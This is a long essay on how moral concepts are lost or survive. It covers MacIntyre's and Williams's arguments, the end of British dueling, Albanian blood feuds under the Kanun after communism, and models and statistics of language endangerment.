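In *After Virtue* (1981), the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre extended Anscombe's diagnosis from a few words to almost the whole moral vocabulary. He asks readers to imagine that the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Later generations try to revive science from charred pages and half-remembered theories. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, adults argue over relativity, evolutionary biology and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, though they know only a little of each theory. Children memorize the surviving parts of the periodic table and chant theorems of Euclid, and hardly anyone realizes that this is not science.

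MacIntyre claims that moral language is in the same state. Kenan Malik (2012), in *a book in progress part 18*, observes that no philosopher has been lynched and no seminar room burned. On MacIntyre's account, the disorder is so deep that it goes unnoticed.

The historian Maurice Cowling, cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Antiliberal Philosopher*, identifies the real catastrophe in MacIntyre's story as the destruction of Aristotelianism in the seventeenth century and the separation of ethics from divine law in the eighteenth. To explain why this mattered, MacIntyre divides the older ethics into three parts: a description of people as they happen to be, a description of people as they would be if they fulfilled their natural purpose, and precepts for getting from the first condition to the second. Modern thinkers dropped the purpose and tried to keep the precepts, which were hard to justify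 without it because they had been instructions for fulfilling it.

MacIntyre's main evidence is that modern moral arguments never seem to end. In a dispute over abortion, one person starts from a woman's rights over her body and another from the prohibition on killing the innocent, and they share no way of weighing the two. But people had endless moral arguments long before the seventeenth century. Pigden quotes a letter in which Cicero teases Trebatius, a lawyer who had just become an Epicurean, by asking how he could defend the civil law if he did everything for his own sake. MacIntyre could answer that Cicero and Trebatius at least agreed that the question was what sort of life is good for a human being. He would then have to show that modern disagreements are of a different kind, since their length alone wouldn't establish that.

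The comparison with science is imperfect because survivors could recover some science by experiment. *There are fragments left*, a blog post on Butterflies and Wheels, objects that science is a method as well as a list of facts, and that people would hardly stop checking claims because schools stopped teaching chemistry. The objection takes the thought experiment a little literally, but it has some merit. Survivors with half a chemistry book could heat a piece of metal in air, find that it had gained weight, and begin to doubt phlogiston. No experiment could correct a mistaken idea of chastity in this way. To restore the purposes that MacIntyre thinks moral words need, people would have to live by them together, which is why his book ends by calling for small communities where they could.

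He also explains the older scheme at length, and many readers have followed his explanation, so it is hard to argue that the scheme has become unintelligible. In most places people have abandoned it and lost the practices that went with it, and the loss of the practices is harder to fix.

### The taboos of Hawaii

MacIntyre's best real example is the Polynesian taboo. In the 1770s Captain James Cook's sailors were surprised to find that people who seemed relaxed about sex strictly forbade men and women to eat together. The islanders told them it was taboo but could explain little more. MacIntyre infers that they no longer understood the prohibition themselves. Drawing on the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, he suggests that such rules start as part of a set of beliefs that gives them a point, and that when the beliefs fade, the rules remain as bare prohibitions that are easy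 to overturn. In 1819 King Kamehameha II of Hawaii ended the eating taboo by eating with women, and the rest of the taboo system ended with it. MacIntyre emphasizes how easily this happened, and asks why anyone should think differently about modern uses of "good" and "right".

The evidence for this story is weaker than it appears. Sailors who barely knew the language were poor interviewers, and people who understand a rule often can't explain it. An English diner asked why he mustn't lick his knife would probably reply that it isn't done. An easy abolition also doesn't show that a rule had become meaningless. Hawaiians had watched foreigners break the taboos for forty years without any punishment from the gods, so many of them may have understood the rule quite well and stopped believing in it. Powerful women at court, whom the taboo restricted, had their own reasons to end it. Some people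 still saw a point in the old religion and resisted. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms for it and died in battle at Kuamoʻo that December, along with many of his followers.

If a rule's easy abolition is a sign that it has lost its point, its survival should count as evidence that it still has one. MacIntyre compares Friedrich Nietzsche to Kamehameha II, who abolished Hawaii's taboos, but Europeans went on saying "good" and "right" after Nietzsche. Most philosophers also kept using the moral "ought" after Anscombe advised them to drop it.

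*Kapu*, the Hawaiian form of "taboo", means "keep out" on a gate in Hawaii today. English speakers call a subject taboo when polite people avoid it. Like "honor", the word has stayed in use while the conduct connected with it changed enormously. A word's new sense can be clear and still be useless as evidence of the old one. Someone who knew only the sign and the English idiom could never work out what the eating rule had been for.

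### How reflection could destroy knowledge

Bernard Williams was interested in people with the opposite difficulty, who remember an old concept and can explain it but can no longer use it sincerely. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge", and called this un-Socratic, since Socrates thought people gain knowledge by examining their lives.

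Williams begins with an imaginary society whose members share a set of thick concepts and have no habit of questioning them. Their judgments can still be factually wrong. In an example from A. W. Moore's *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003), a charge of infidelity fails if the accused person broke no agreement. Members make such judgments carefully and correct each other's mistakes, and Williams says they often have knowledge. The question of whether their concepts are the best anyone could have has never come up, so they aren't claiming that they are. An outsider who dislikes the concepts therefore can't dismiss the judgments as false on that ground.

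When people learn how other peoples live, or how their own customs arose, they may ask whether they should think in terms of a moral concept they use. Some of them lose the outlook that gave the concept its point, and can then no longer apply it in earnest. Bernard Williams's example is chastity, which he thought modern societies had given up, lost or drifted away from.

Reflection does not give them new ethical knowledge to replace the old. According to The Observer (2011), an American student newspaper, Williams's reason is that people looking for the truth about ethics as a whole fall back on very general concepts. They can't tell from a concept like "right" what to look for in the world, so the facts can't correct their use of it the way a broken agreement can settle a charge of infidelity. They no longer know, as they once did, that certain acts were unchaste, even though nobody has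 shown that any of those judgments was mistaken.

The argument's own example shows where it can go wrong. A society calls certain acts forbidden because it believes a god forbids them, then comes to doubt that the god exists. Its members can no longer call anything forbidden or permitted. But if the god never existed, they never knew that anything was forbidden, and they have lost only a false belief.

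Williams's argument needs cases in which the old judgments remain true, and Moore's account of what reflection does helps to find them. Advances in history or the study of human nature show that some of the beliefs behind a concept are false. The concept itself can't be false, however, and the judgments people made with it may have been correct. Whether a husband broke his promise does not depend on anyone's theory of marriage. The argument is therefore most convincing where the false belief explained why people cared about a concept, and least convincing where it was part of what they were asserting.

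The American philosopher Warren Quinn wrote in *Reflection and the Loss of Moral Knowledge* that Williams's view makes ethics objective only when it is philosophically naive. Moore, citing Quinn, also raises a difficulty with an analogy Williams offered, in which only current pupils may use a school's slang. A former pupil can no longer use the slang name for the dining hall, though he can see that pupils who use it speak truly. But he can still say "the dining hall", so he has lost a way of speaking but no knowledge. If thick concepts are like the slang, reflection destroys no knowledge. If they are unlike it because no neutral words pick out the same cases, the analogy does not explain how reflection destroys knowledge.

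### Moore's defense and its limits

Moore argued against Williams's doctrine in 1991 and later came to defend part of it. His most serious charge is that the doctrine is incoherent, and it draws on Williams's own book on Descartes, which says that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If two people with different thick concepts both have knowledge, it must be possible to explain how they can both know things about the same world. Giving that explanation requires standing back from both sets of concepts, which is reflection. So their knowledge must be able to survive reflection after all.

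Moore replies that one can recognize that somebody knows something without having that knowledge oneself. A historian may learn enough about a convent to see that the abbess judged her nuns correctly. The historian mentions the abbess's concepts without using them, much as someone can remark that "cats" has four letters without talking about cats.

Moore offers an analogy with time. In 1960 people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that this was knowledge, but they can't share it, because the moment from which it was true has passed. They can say that no one had walked on the moon before 1969, but people in 1960 weren't thinking about 1969. Moore concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because anyone can still make the old statement about the moon, though it would now be false, while Williams's people can't make the old ethical judgment at all. In *More on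 Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection*, Moore (2024) returned to the charge of incoherence and again relied on the idea that ethical knowledge belongs to a point of view.

The reply succeeds, in that Williams's claim does not contradict itself. It leaves open why people can't simply go back. Nobody can return to 1960, but an ethical outlook is not a date, and Moore admits that he is much more skeptical about this part of the doctrine. Williams himself thought that social forces might restore a lost concept, though only if they also stopped people from thinking too hard about what they were doing. (Whether a past outlook is a real option for people now is a question he treated separately.)

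Moore's strongest example is a concept that people use to draw a distinction they believe is genetic. When they discover that there is no such genetic difference, they abandon the concept. It is hard to see how they could ever sincerely use it again, knowing that the distinction is arbitrary.

Chastity is different because reflective people still use the concept in earnest. Anscombe, as reflective as any philosopher in England, put "unchaste" on her short list of words worth keeping, and plenty of religious people today use the concept while knowing the history of marriage and some psychology. Williams could reply that he was describing a loss to societies, and that a few individuals don't refute him. But then someone who wants the concept back can join the people who still have it, as a lapsed Catholic can relearn the old sense of accidie from a priest.

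Reflection comes closest to making a return to a moral concept impossible when it exposes a falsehood on which the concept depended, and people have the least reason to regret losing such concepts. When reflection has only weakened people's confidence in a concept, return is difficult but possible.

### What it takes to have a concept

These disputes depend partly on what it means to have a concept. In "Losing Your Concepts" (1988), the American philosopher Cora Diamond argued that it means being able to take part in a life that includes the concept. She thought the common definition, knowing which things to group under a word, left out most of what matters. A biologist could identify every specimen of *Homo sapiens* correctly and still fall well short of having the concept of a human being. People who have it give their children names, mourn their dead and feel that a stranger in trouble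 is one of them. Saying that "human being" also expresses approval doesn't account for this difference.

Part of that ability is seeing how a concept might apply more widely. Amadeusz Just discusses an example in *Cora Diamond on Ethics*, a review of a collection of essays on Diamond's work. Diamond had assumed that ideas of friendship could extend to titmice but not to hippopotamuses. Then she saw films of whales and their Greenpeace rescuers, and decided that she had probably been too narrow. In Just's reading, the films touched her imagination without proving anything to her about the mental capacities of whales, and another viewer could have remained unmoved without misusing the word "friend".

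If Diamond is right, the country with no courts has kept less than its consistent use of "criminal" suggests. A list of correct applications would also preserve less of a value than it appears to. Later readers could use the list to sort the old cases, but not to understand why those cases mattered or to judge new ones.

David Cerbone, in an essay that Just reviews, argues that the concept of hope may be impossible to lose because it connects with so much else in human life, including the ways people talk about time and possibility. Just doubts that this complexity sets hope apart from emotions that Cerbone considers easier to remove, because fear is also closely connected with language. But in Taylor's account of the Crow, war's many connections with the rest of Crow life made its end more destructive. Perhaps a concept with many connections is hard to lose, but its loss does more damage.

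Roger Teichmann's "Conceptual Corruption", in the same collection, asks whether people can lose concepts at all. Chemists gave up phlogiston long ago, but people can still say "there is no phlogiston" and mean something by it, which they couldn't do if they had entirely lost the concept. Teichmann thinks Diamond's broader view still allows for real losses, since there is more to a concept than picking out the things it applies to. He adds that if losing a concept can be a misfortune, having one might be too.

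Anscombe plainly thought the moral "ought" had outlived its setting, and Teichmann considers whether she should call the word senseless or say it has a special sense. He thinks either answer will do, because confused use produces confused meaning. That seems right, and it makes the choice less important. A word can have enough meaning for people to use it in arguments and still be confused where they rely on it most.

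Teichmann also suggests that the muddle would show up as question-begging, abrupt changes of subject and conclusions that don't follow, clustered around a favored expression such as "morally ought", "elitist" or "best practice". An observer can compare how the same people talk about other subjects of similar difficulty. If they are just as muddled there, the problem is probably their thinking in general, but if they are clear about everything else, the expression is more likely to be the source, and Teichmann thinks a kind of dishonesty or inauthenticity may lie behind it.

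MacIntyre's claim of a hidden disorder in moral language needs a test of this sort, because without one, any evidence would be compatible with a disorder that nobody can see. The conversations would be hard to score, since a philosopher who already distrusts "ought" will hear evasions where the word's defenders hear an ordinary moral argument.

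## The decline and return of honor codes

"Honor" is another word that people kept using after they gave up much of the conduct that went with it. Its history is easier to check than the history of "ought", because people who fought over their honor followed rules and had witnesses. The British duel and the Albanian blood feud are two of the best documented cases. The duel died out in the nineteenth century, while the feud seemed close to dying out in the twentieth but then came back.

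### How an honor code works

In a Big Think interview, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah explains honor as an entitlement to respect under a code. People have a sense of honor if they care whether they are entitled to that respect. A working code needs a group of peers whose opinion counts, a standard of conduct, a right to respect that members can lose by falling short, and a recognized way to regain it. A *Book Review* of Tamler Sommers's *Why Honor Matters* quotes him as saying that honor codes are local and that honor is real only when people acknowledge it. This was also true of Crow war honors.

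Respect can mean esteem for what someone has achieved, or the basic standing that all members of a group share. The Duke of Wellington was more esteemed than almost anyone in Britain because he had beaten Napoleon at Waterloo. But he had the same right as any other gentleman to have his word believed, and his victories couldn't make up for losing that right.

The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, writes that moral philosophers usually treat honor as a state of conscience, the absence of self-reproach. Public honors, by contrast, settle reputations that would otherwise be in doubt. This difference makes insults dangerous, because a man may know he is honest and still lose his honor by letting a public accusation stand.

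Wellington faced such an accusation in 1829, when he was prime minister and trying to pass a law that would let Catholics sit in Parliament. The Earl of Winchilsea, who opposed the law, publicly accused him of dishonesty and, according to The New York Review of Books, refused to apologize. Each man then acted through a second, a friend who was supposed to seek a settlement before anyone fought. The seconds carried letters between them, and when no apology came, Wellington challenged Winchilsea to a duel. The seconds then arranged the place, the distance and the signal to fire.

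Wellington was demanding "satisfaction", which did not require hitting anyone. By standing to be shot at, the insulted man showed that he valued his honor above his life, and the other man showed that he would answer for his words. Their peers then regarded the quarrel as closed, even if nobody was hurt. On Battersea Fields the duke's shot missed, Winchilsea fired into the air, and his second, Lord Falmouth, produced a written apology, though none of this showed whether Wellington had been honest. In *An Awkward Encounter*, Appiah (2010) writes that Wellington ended the meeting by telling Falmouth that he had "nothing to do with these matters", raising two fingers to the brim of his hat, wishing both men good morning and getting back on his horse.

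### Berger on honor and dignity

In 1970 the sociologist Peter Berger wrote in "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor" that honor had about the same standing as chastity, and that people who claimed to have lost it were more likely to cause amusement than sympathy. He took the modern attitude to insults as evidence. A court will consider how much an insult harmed someone's business or reputation, but it has little to offer a person whose only complaint is the insult itself.

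Berger, quoted in *Teaching Honor and Dignity*, calls honor "a source of solidarity among social equals and a demarcation line against inferiors". Dignity, by contrast, belongs to a person as a human being, apart from any role or norm that society imposes.

Berger's explanation for the change starts with institutions. A knight or an officer knew who he was because of his role, so an attack on his standing in it was an attack on him. Modern people move between an employer, a family, a church and a political party, and can leave most of them. They tend to think of their real self as what is left without these roles, and dignity belongs to that self. A clerk who loses his job keeps his dignity, as would a gentleman who ignored a challenge. For people who think this way, an insult to their role doesn't threaten what they care about most, so they have little reason to defend their honor.

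Berger saw a gain as well as a loss in the decline of honor, because he connected the idea of dignity with the rights of people whom the old codes had ranked at the bottom or left out. He also expected honor to return if institutions regained their hold on people, so a revival of honor anywhere tests his theory.

The theory that honor codes decline as people identify less with their roles fits the end of dueling rather badly. A cavalry officer in 1855 probably identified with his regiment about as strongly as his father had in 1825. Yet the father might have had to fight a duel over an insult, while the son's fellow officers would have thought him a fool for doing so. Identification with roles weakens over generations, so some faster change must have ended dueling.

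### How dueling ended in Britain

Dueling had shaped the lives of British gentlemen for about three centuries. According to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, less than three decades after the duel at Battersea Fields, no one, let alone a prime minister, could have fought a duel certain of escaping legal and moral blame.

Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that dueling ended without any new argument against it. It was already illegal in Britain when the Duke of Wellington fought a duel as prime minister in 1829. The churches condemned it, and critics had long pointed out that winning a duel doesn't show who was telling the truth. Gentlemen knew this and fought anyway, because the men whose respect they needed would have despised them for refusing.

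In Appiah's account, dueling ended when honor itself changed, so that a man who defended his honor with a pistol looked ridiculous. Part of the reason was that dueling no longer set gentlemen apart. Francis Bacon had predicted in 1614 that men of birth would abandon the practice once barber-surgeons and butchers took it up, and by the 1830s linen drapers were fighting duels. Newspapers also let people outside the gentry follow duels and laugh at them. New Humanist's review of the book partly credits the spread of democracy and the new power of public opinion. In 1844 the army's revised Articles of War declared that it suited the character of honorable men to apologize for an insult and to accept an apology.

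The change to the Articles of War is good evidence for Appiah's view that people redirected honor rather than losing it. The officers were still peers who cared about each other's respect, and a man who lost that respect could still win it back, now through an apology instead of an exchange of shots. Appiah thinks reformers can use honor in the same way against the killing of women in the name of family honor. Sharon Krause (2011) notes in her review of *The Honor Code* that many modern readers find the language of honor quaint or pernicious and might think its decline "so much the better".

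Appiah's explanation has two weaknesses. Ridicule may have been a sign that gentlemen had already stopped believing in the duel, in which case something else changed their minds. And if honor is any entitlement to respect under any code, it can hardly ever be lost, because every group respects something. The test used for accidie was whether earlier holders of the value would pick out mostly the same cases for similar reasons, and honor passes it only in part. A gentleman of 1800 would have recognized the honesty and courage that officers admired in 1850, but he would not have thought a man honorable who answered a public charge of lying by writing to his lawyer.

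So the wider value survived in an altered form, and the British abandoned the part of it that required dueling. That part has also become impossible to practice. Two Englishmen could still fight with pistols, but their friends would not think less of either for refusing, so the duel could not restore anyone's honor. The dueling code is still intelligible, since readers of nineteenth-century novels have little trouble seeing why the characters fight, and it is extremely well recorded. Berger's evidence about insults shows that people no longer treat an insult as a serious injury, although they can still understand why Wellington did.

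### Counting moral words in books

The writer James Bowman believes that speakers of English and other European languages have almost stopped using the word "honor," according to The New York Sun's *The Meaning of Honor*.

Researchers have tried to measure changes in moral vocabulary by using Google Books, a collection of scanned books, to track how often a word appears each year as a share of all the words printed. Pelin Kesebir and Selin Kesebir reported in 2012 that general moral terms such as virtue, decency and conscience became less frequent in American books over the twentieth century, as did most of the fifty virtue words they examined.

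Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, charted 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007 and found a less even pattern. Use of words for purity and for morality in general, such as "good", "bad" and "evil", fell steeply until around 1980 and then rebounded sharply. Use of words about harm and care rose sharply after 1980, while use of words for group loyalty rose steadily throughout the century.

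The rebound matters because a downward trend fitted to a whole century can hide a recovery near its end. The rise in loyalty words is also some evidence against the idea that people stopped defining themselves by their groups, which Berger's theory seems to imply, though loyalty and honor are different things. These trends are for sets of words, and a single word like "honor" could trend in the opposite direction from the rest of its set.

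Even a chart of "honor" alone would be hard to interpret. The count would include a lawyer saying "Your Honor" and a dinner in honor of a retiring dean, along with a man defending his honor. News of honor killings would raise it. Libraries have also collected more scientific and technical books, so the share of moral words could fall even if novelists and preachers used them as much as ever. People may also write less about a value because they take it for granted, which may explain later theologians' silence about accidie.

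Researchers also need to be careful about expecting a decline. *The illusion of moral decline* begins with a lament over the final collapse of morality. The lament sounds recent, but the Roman historian Livy wrote it more than 2,000 years ago. Word counts are decent evidence that the moral vocabulary of printed books has shifted, but they can't show whether people have abandoned a value or stopped understanding it.

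### The Kanun under communism

The Kanun is the customary law of northern Albania. People there generally attribute it to Lekë Dukagjini, a fifteenth-century nobleman, and elders passed it on by word of mouth. The Franciscan priest Shtjefën Gjeçov compiled the best-known written version, published in 1933. Pritchard (2014), in *Albanian Law and Nation-Building in Northern Albania and Kosovo*, therefore treats the text as an early twentieth-century codification of customary practices.

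Most of the Kanun is about ordinary matters such as marriage, property and hospitality. Outsiders know it best for its rules on *gjakmarrja*, "the taking of the blood", by which a family restores its honor after someone kills one of its members. In Gjeçov's text the killer must tell the victim's family what he has done and must not take the dead man's weapon. The victim's kin may kill any man in the killer's family during the first twenty-four hours, but only the killer after that. They may not kill women or children. A family could also grant a truce by giving its *besa*, or word of honor. If mediators arranged a settlement, the killer's family served a meal of peace to the victim's relatives, and a cross on the killer's house marked the end of the feud.

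The communist government that ruled Albania from 1945 to 1991 disarmed the population and made revenge killing a crime. In *Feud narratives*, a study of the remote Shala Valley, Mustafa and Young (2008) report that feuds became much rarer but did not stop. Bardoshi, in *Albanian Communism and Legal Pluralism*, asks why people kept applying the Kanun, given that nation-states usually try to destroy competing legal systems.

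The government's uneven treatment of the Kanun is part of the answer. Schwandner-Sievers (2012) reports in *Invoking a Culture* that the government cruelly suppressed the customs that competed with its rule but took the idea of *besa* into its ideology. Other customs hardly changed, including hospitality and the rule that a bride moves in with her husband's family. Much of the setting in which honor made sense therefore still existed in 1991.

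### What came back after 1991

When the regime fell, families had to divide up the collective farms, and disputes over boundaries and water revived old feuds. The police and courts were weak, and in 1997 public order collapsed. That year, the Christian Science Monitor's *In Albania, A Return to 'Eye for Eye'* reported that feuds had spread from the north to the capital and the south. A former judge said that without police or courts, people were under great public pressure to finish matters themselves.

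Berger expected honor to return when institutions grew stronger again, but in Albania it returned when the state lost control. His theory can still explain this if the institution that mattered was the family. A man who could not rely on the police needed his brothers and cousins, whose reputation protected him, so his role in the family became very important to him again. This suggests that people may adopt a detached, modern view of their roles partly because a state protects them, and that they can give it up fairly quickly when the protection ends.

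Other explanations have less to do with identity. Schwandner-Sievers cites the anthropologist Clarissa de Waal, who traced the revived feuds to extreme scarcity and fights over resources. In her own fieldwork, Schwandner-Sievers found villagers appealing to the Kanun to support claims to land and local authority. She points out that people who follow a custom may never mention the Kanun and call it "our ways" instead. Someone who cites it to justify a claim may be reinventing the tradition.

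Mustafa and Young carried out 28 structured interviews in the Shala Valley in 2005 and 2007. Bookstalls in the cities sold copies of the Kanun, but people who knew it well had learned it from their elders. They still had words for honor, blood owed and truce, and held strong opinions about whether particular killings had followed the rules.

In 1991, two sisters set out to avenge their father. His killer was in prison, so they aimed at the killer's nephew, whom they had never seen. The rifle did not fire. By local custom the nephew should then have gone free, because "the rifle has forgiven him", but the sisters tried again and killed him. A bystander complained to the researchers that the sisters had gone after the wrong person, ignored the Kanun, and put the last surviving man of their own family at risk.

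The bystander's complaint is strong evidence that the value was still intelligible, because he could apply its rules to a new case and explain what had gone wrong. The sisters' conduct did not show the same understanding, and other cases are worse. A foreign mediator tried for six months to persuade one family to wait for a murderer to leave prison instead of killing his three-year-old son, and failed. ACQJ's *The "orders" of the Canon of Lek Dukagjin are still applied* describes the 2015 killing of a 17-year-old girl and her grandfather, although the code strictly forbids killing women. In 28 percent of the feud cases that Mustafa and Young collected, the killing was within a kin group, which the Kanun treats as a waste of one's own blood. At his first hearing, the 42-year-old man who murdered the politician Azem Hajdari said he was too young to know the Kanun in detail.

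Several Albanian experts concluded that the revived feuds were a "bastardisation" of the Kanun. Schwandner-Sievers thinks this view relies on a romantic picture of the past. A law code describes how people should behave, and Gjeçov, whom she calls a passionate nationalist, adjusted his text to fit his ideals. People also killed the wrong person in earlier feuds. The American writer Rose Wilder Lane recorded a case in 1923 in which a husband shot the son of the man who had abducted his wife. Without similar interviews from 1900, nobody can say how much more often people break the rules now. The disappearance of the institutions that used to settle feuds is easier to establish, so it is stronger evidence that the revived feuds distorted the Kanun.

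### Who could end a feud

In the old system, a hereditary leader called the *bajraktar*, or banner holder, could take a pledge, such as a gun or a watch, from each side in a dispute. Each side then chose elders to represent it, and the council of elders ruled on the case. If a family rejected the ruling, the bajraktar's men could cut down its trees, burn its house or drive it out of the village.

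The system could be brutal. Villagers in Shala told Mustafa and Young about a bajraktar's men who demanded a pledge from a group that had no part in the original dispute. When the group refused, the men opened fire and eight people died. The elders eventually evened the score by marrying two sisters, aged seventeen and eighteen, to men on the other side. (Whether anyone should want such institutions back is a separate question.)

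By the time of the interviews, bajraktar was only an inherited title. The National Reconciliation Committee, founded in 1995, sent respected older men to negotiate between families, but it could not protect anyone or enforce an agreement, and even a besa was sometimes broken. People often distrusted mediators, and ACQJ quotes a complaint that many "pseudo-associations" try to mediate for their own benefit.

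Reconciliation could work without the old leaders. In Kosovo in the early 1990s, the folklorist Anton Çetta led mass meetings where Albanian families forgave each other's killings and ended as many as 1,200 feuds at a single gathering. They met in secret because the Serbian authorities had banned public meetings, and the common threat gave people a reason to see feuding as killing their brothers. This supports Appiah, since forgiving became honorable in front of people whose respect mattered to the families. But the meetings also depended on an unusual political crisis that mediators in Albania could hardly recreate.

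The number of remaining feuds is unclear. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) describes them as few, declining and mostly confined to the north. Garden Court Chambers' *Albanian blood feuds* disputes the official figures and quotes the widow of a feud victim, who says that families never report a feud to the police. Global Initiative's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups* puts the death toll at 9,500 or more between 1991 and 2008, but notes that the line between feuds and mafia killings is blurred. Some killers call an ordinary murder a blood feud because it sounds more honorable, which would hardly help them if people no longer respected the Kanun.

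Some families probably abandoned the feud for a time. The anthropologist Berit Backer, writing about Kosovo in 1983, found that people could still recite a man's duty to avenge his brother, but she claimed that nobody acted on it any more. She was somewhat too optimistic, since some feuds had continued. People who know a rule can quickly start following it again, and many did within ten years.

The most serious loss in northern Albania is that men often could no longer end a feud with honor, because there was nobody whose ruling both families would accept. They could still take revenge, which required only a gun and neighbors who would count the killing as taking blood. *The Haunting Persistence of Albanian Blood Feuds* (The World, 2013) describes a group of men who met over coffee and brandy to try to settle a feud. One of them said that under the Kanun, a man who forgives ranks above one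 who avenges. But Tonin, the victim's brother, refused to see anyone about it, and his relatives could only keep trying.

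## What disappears when a language dies

The people of the Shala Valley lost the institutions that used to end feuds, but they kept their language, so they could still argue about whether a killing had followed the rules. A community that gives up its language can, within a few decades, lose both its moral vocabulary and the people who correct each other's use of it. Linguists broadly agree that thousands of languages are in danger but disagree about how much else is lost when a language dies.

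### How a community stops speaking its language

Language shift is a community's move from its own language to another, usually over a few generations. It can happen without anyone choosing it. *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a collection of short essays, includes an account of the Hualapai of Arizona by Lucille Watahomigie, who ran the tribe's bilingual school program, and the linguist Akira Yamamoto. Schools taught Hualapai children in English. The pupils left speaking English, and when they married they spoke it to their own children.

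In 1982, interviewers visited 59 Hualapai homes and talked to the parents of 157 pupils. Hualapai was the main language in the homes of 92 percent of the pupils, yet the children mostly spoke English, even at home. A visitor who listened only to the adults would have thought the language was secure.

*New Knowledge*, by Campbell, Heaton and colleagues, reports findings from the Catalogue of Endangered Languages, which uses a scale that follows a language's decline. People first stop using the language in government and at work. They then use it alongside another language in social life, and later mainly at home. Eventually the other language replaces it there too, and the old one may survive only in ceremonies. Meanwhile, parents who know the language stop speaking it to their children, until only some grandparents speak it, and then only a few very old people.

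Michael Krauss, a linguist at the University of Alaska, called a language moribund once children no longer learn it. He thought it made little difference to the outcome whether the youngest speaker was 90 or 9. But for values, the order in which people stop using the language in different settings probably does matter. They lose occasions to use its words for conduct in councils and public disputes early, but can keep using its words for scolding a child as long as they speak the language at home.

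### How many languages, and how fast

Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 29th edition (2026). Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) breaks down a slightly lower count of 7,159, of which 3,193 are endangered, 3,479 are stable, and 487 are institutional, meaning that governments, schools and the media use them. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that "living" includes languages nobody speaks as a first language any more, as long as a community still identifies with them. Ethnologue classes 337 languages as dormant, with no proficient speakers left but some social use, and 454 as extinct.

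Campbell and his colleagues counted 227 languages known to have become extinct since 1960, a rate of 4.3 a year, or about one every three months. The abstract of their talk, *New knowledge* (2013), gives a rate of 3.5 a year. Both rates are far below the often-repeated figure of one language every two weeks, which also appears in the United Nations' *Youth voices on multilingual education* (2026). The Rosetta Project's *New Estimates on the Rate of Global Language Loss* suggests that the two-week figure came from Krauss's guess that 3,000 of the world's 6,000 languages would die in the coming century, or 30 a year.

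The slower measured rate is not very reassuring, because a language becomes extinct only when its last speaker dies, often decades after children stopped learning it. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) studied 6,511 spoken languages and classed 37 percent as threatened or worse. For languages that were not being passed on to children, they used the number of first-language speakers, the state of transmission and the age structure of the population to estimate when the last speakers would die.

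The study estimates that the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that at least 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by 2100. The forecast assumes that nobody intervenes to help children learn these languages. It is conservative because it also assumes that parents will keep passing on every language they now pass on normally. The 1,500 languages are about 23 percent of those in the study, well below the 90 percent that Krauss thought might be dead or doomed by then. Children still speak about 950 endangered languages, according to the University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018), though the proportion of children learning them is falling.

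Bromham and her colleagues also tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment. Languages with fewer speakers were more endangered, as were those in areas with more roads and in countries where people spent more years at school. Their best model explained 34 percent of the variation and could not account for past massacres or the removal of children from their parents. The schooling result is only a correlation based on national averages, but it fits what happened to the Hualapai.

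About a third of the 1,500 languages have little or no documentation, which is the most worrying finding for recovering values. Once the last speakers die, later people will have neither a teacher nor much of a record. Related languages may help later readers understand a few surviving texts, but those languages can die too. Campbell and his colleagues found that all the languages in 100 of roughly 420 language families had already died.

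### A model of two competing languages

In 2003 the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz published a simple model of why one language replaces another. Everyone in it speaks only one of two languages, X or Y. The share of people who speak X is *x*. The status of X, *s*, is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic advantages of speaking it. Y has the remaining share, 1 − *x*, and the remaining status, 1 − *s*.

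Each speaker of Y switches to X at the rate *s*·*x*ᵃ, and each speaker of X switches to Y at the rate (1 − *s*)·(1 − *x*)ᵃ. Multiplying each rate by the share of people who could make that switch gives the change in *x* over time:

dx/dt = (1 − x)·s·xᵃ − x·(1 − s)·(1 − x)ᵃ

The exponent *a* controls how strongly a language's share of speakers affects the rate at which other people adopt it. If *a* is 1, doubling the share doubles the rate at which each non-speaker adopts the language, and if *a* is larger, the rate more than doubles. According to *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, the equation can describe how the shares of Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua speakers changed in the twentieth century with an *a* of 1.31, give or take 0.25, and a status between 0.26 and 0.46.

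The shares stop changing when the two terms are equal. That happens when everyone speaks the same language, and at one point in between. To find that point, divide both terms by x(1 − x), which leaves:

s·xᵃ⁻¹ = (1 − s)·(1 − x)ᵃ⁻¹

Rearranging gives the ratio of X speakers to Y speakers:

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1))

If *s* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.31, the right-hand side is 1.5 to the power of about 3.2, or 3.7. Language X therefore needs 3.7 speakers for every speaker of Y, or about 79 percent of the population. With only half the population, it would lose three speakers for every two it gained.

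The balance at 79 percent is unstable. At 80 percent, X gains speakers, which makes it more attractive, so it gains still more until Y is gone. At 78 percent, the same process runs in the other direction. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) points out that the two languages could coexist if *a* were below 1, because numbers would then have a weaker pull. The threshold depends heavily on status:

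| Status of the language (*s*) | Share of speakers it needs to survive, if *a* = 1.31 |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 97% |
| 0.40 | 79% |
| 0.46 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 6% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. At a status of 0.4, moving *a* from one end of its margin of error to the other changes the threshold from 67 percent to more than 99 percent. Researchers fitted the model to minority languages that were declining, so a good fit can't show that every minority language must die. Bromham and her colleagues found that languages bordering many others are, on average, less endangered. People who regularly meet speakers of neighboring languages often learn those languages and keep their own.

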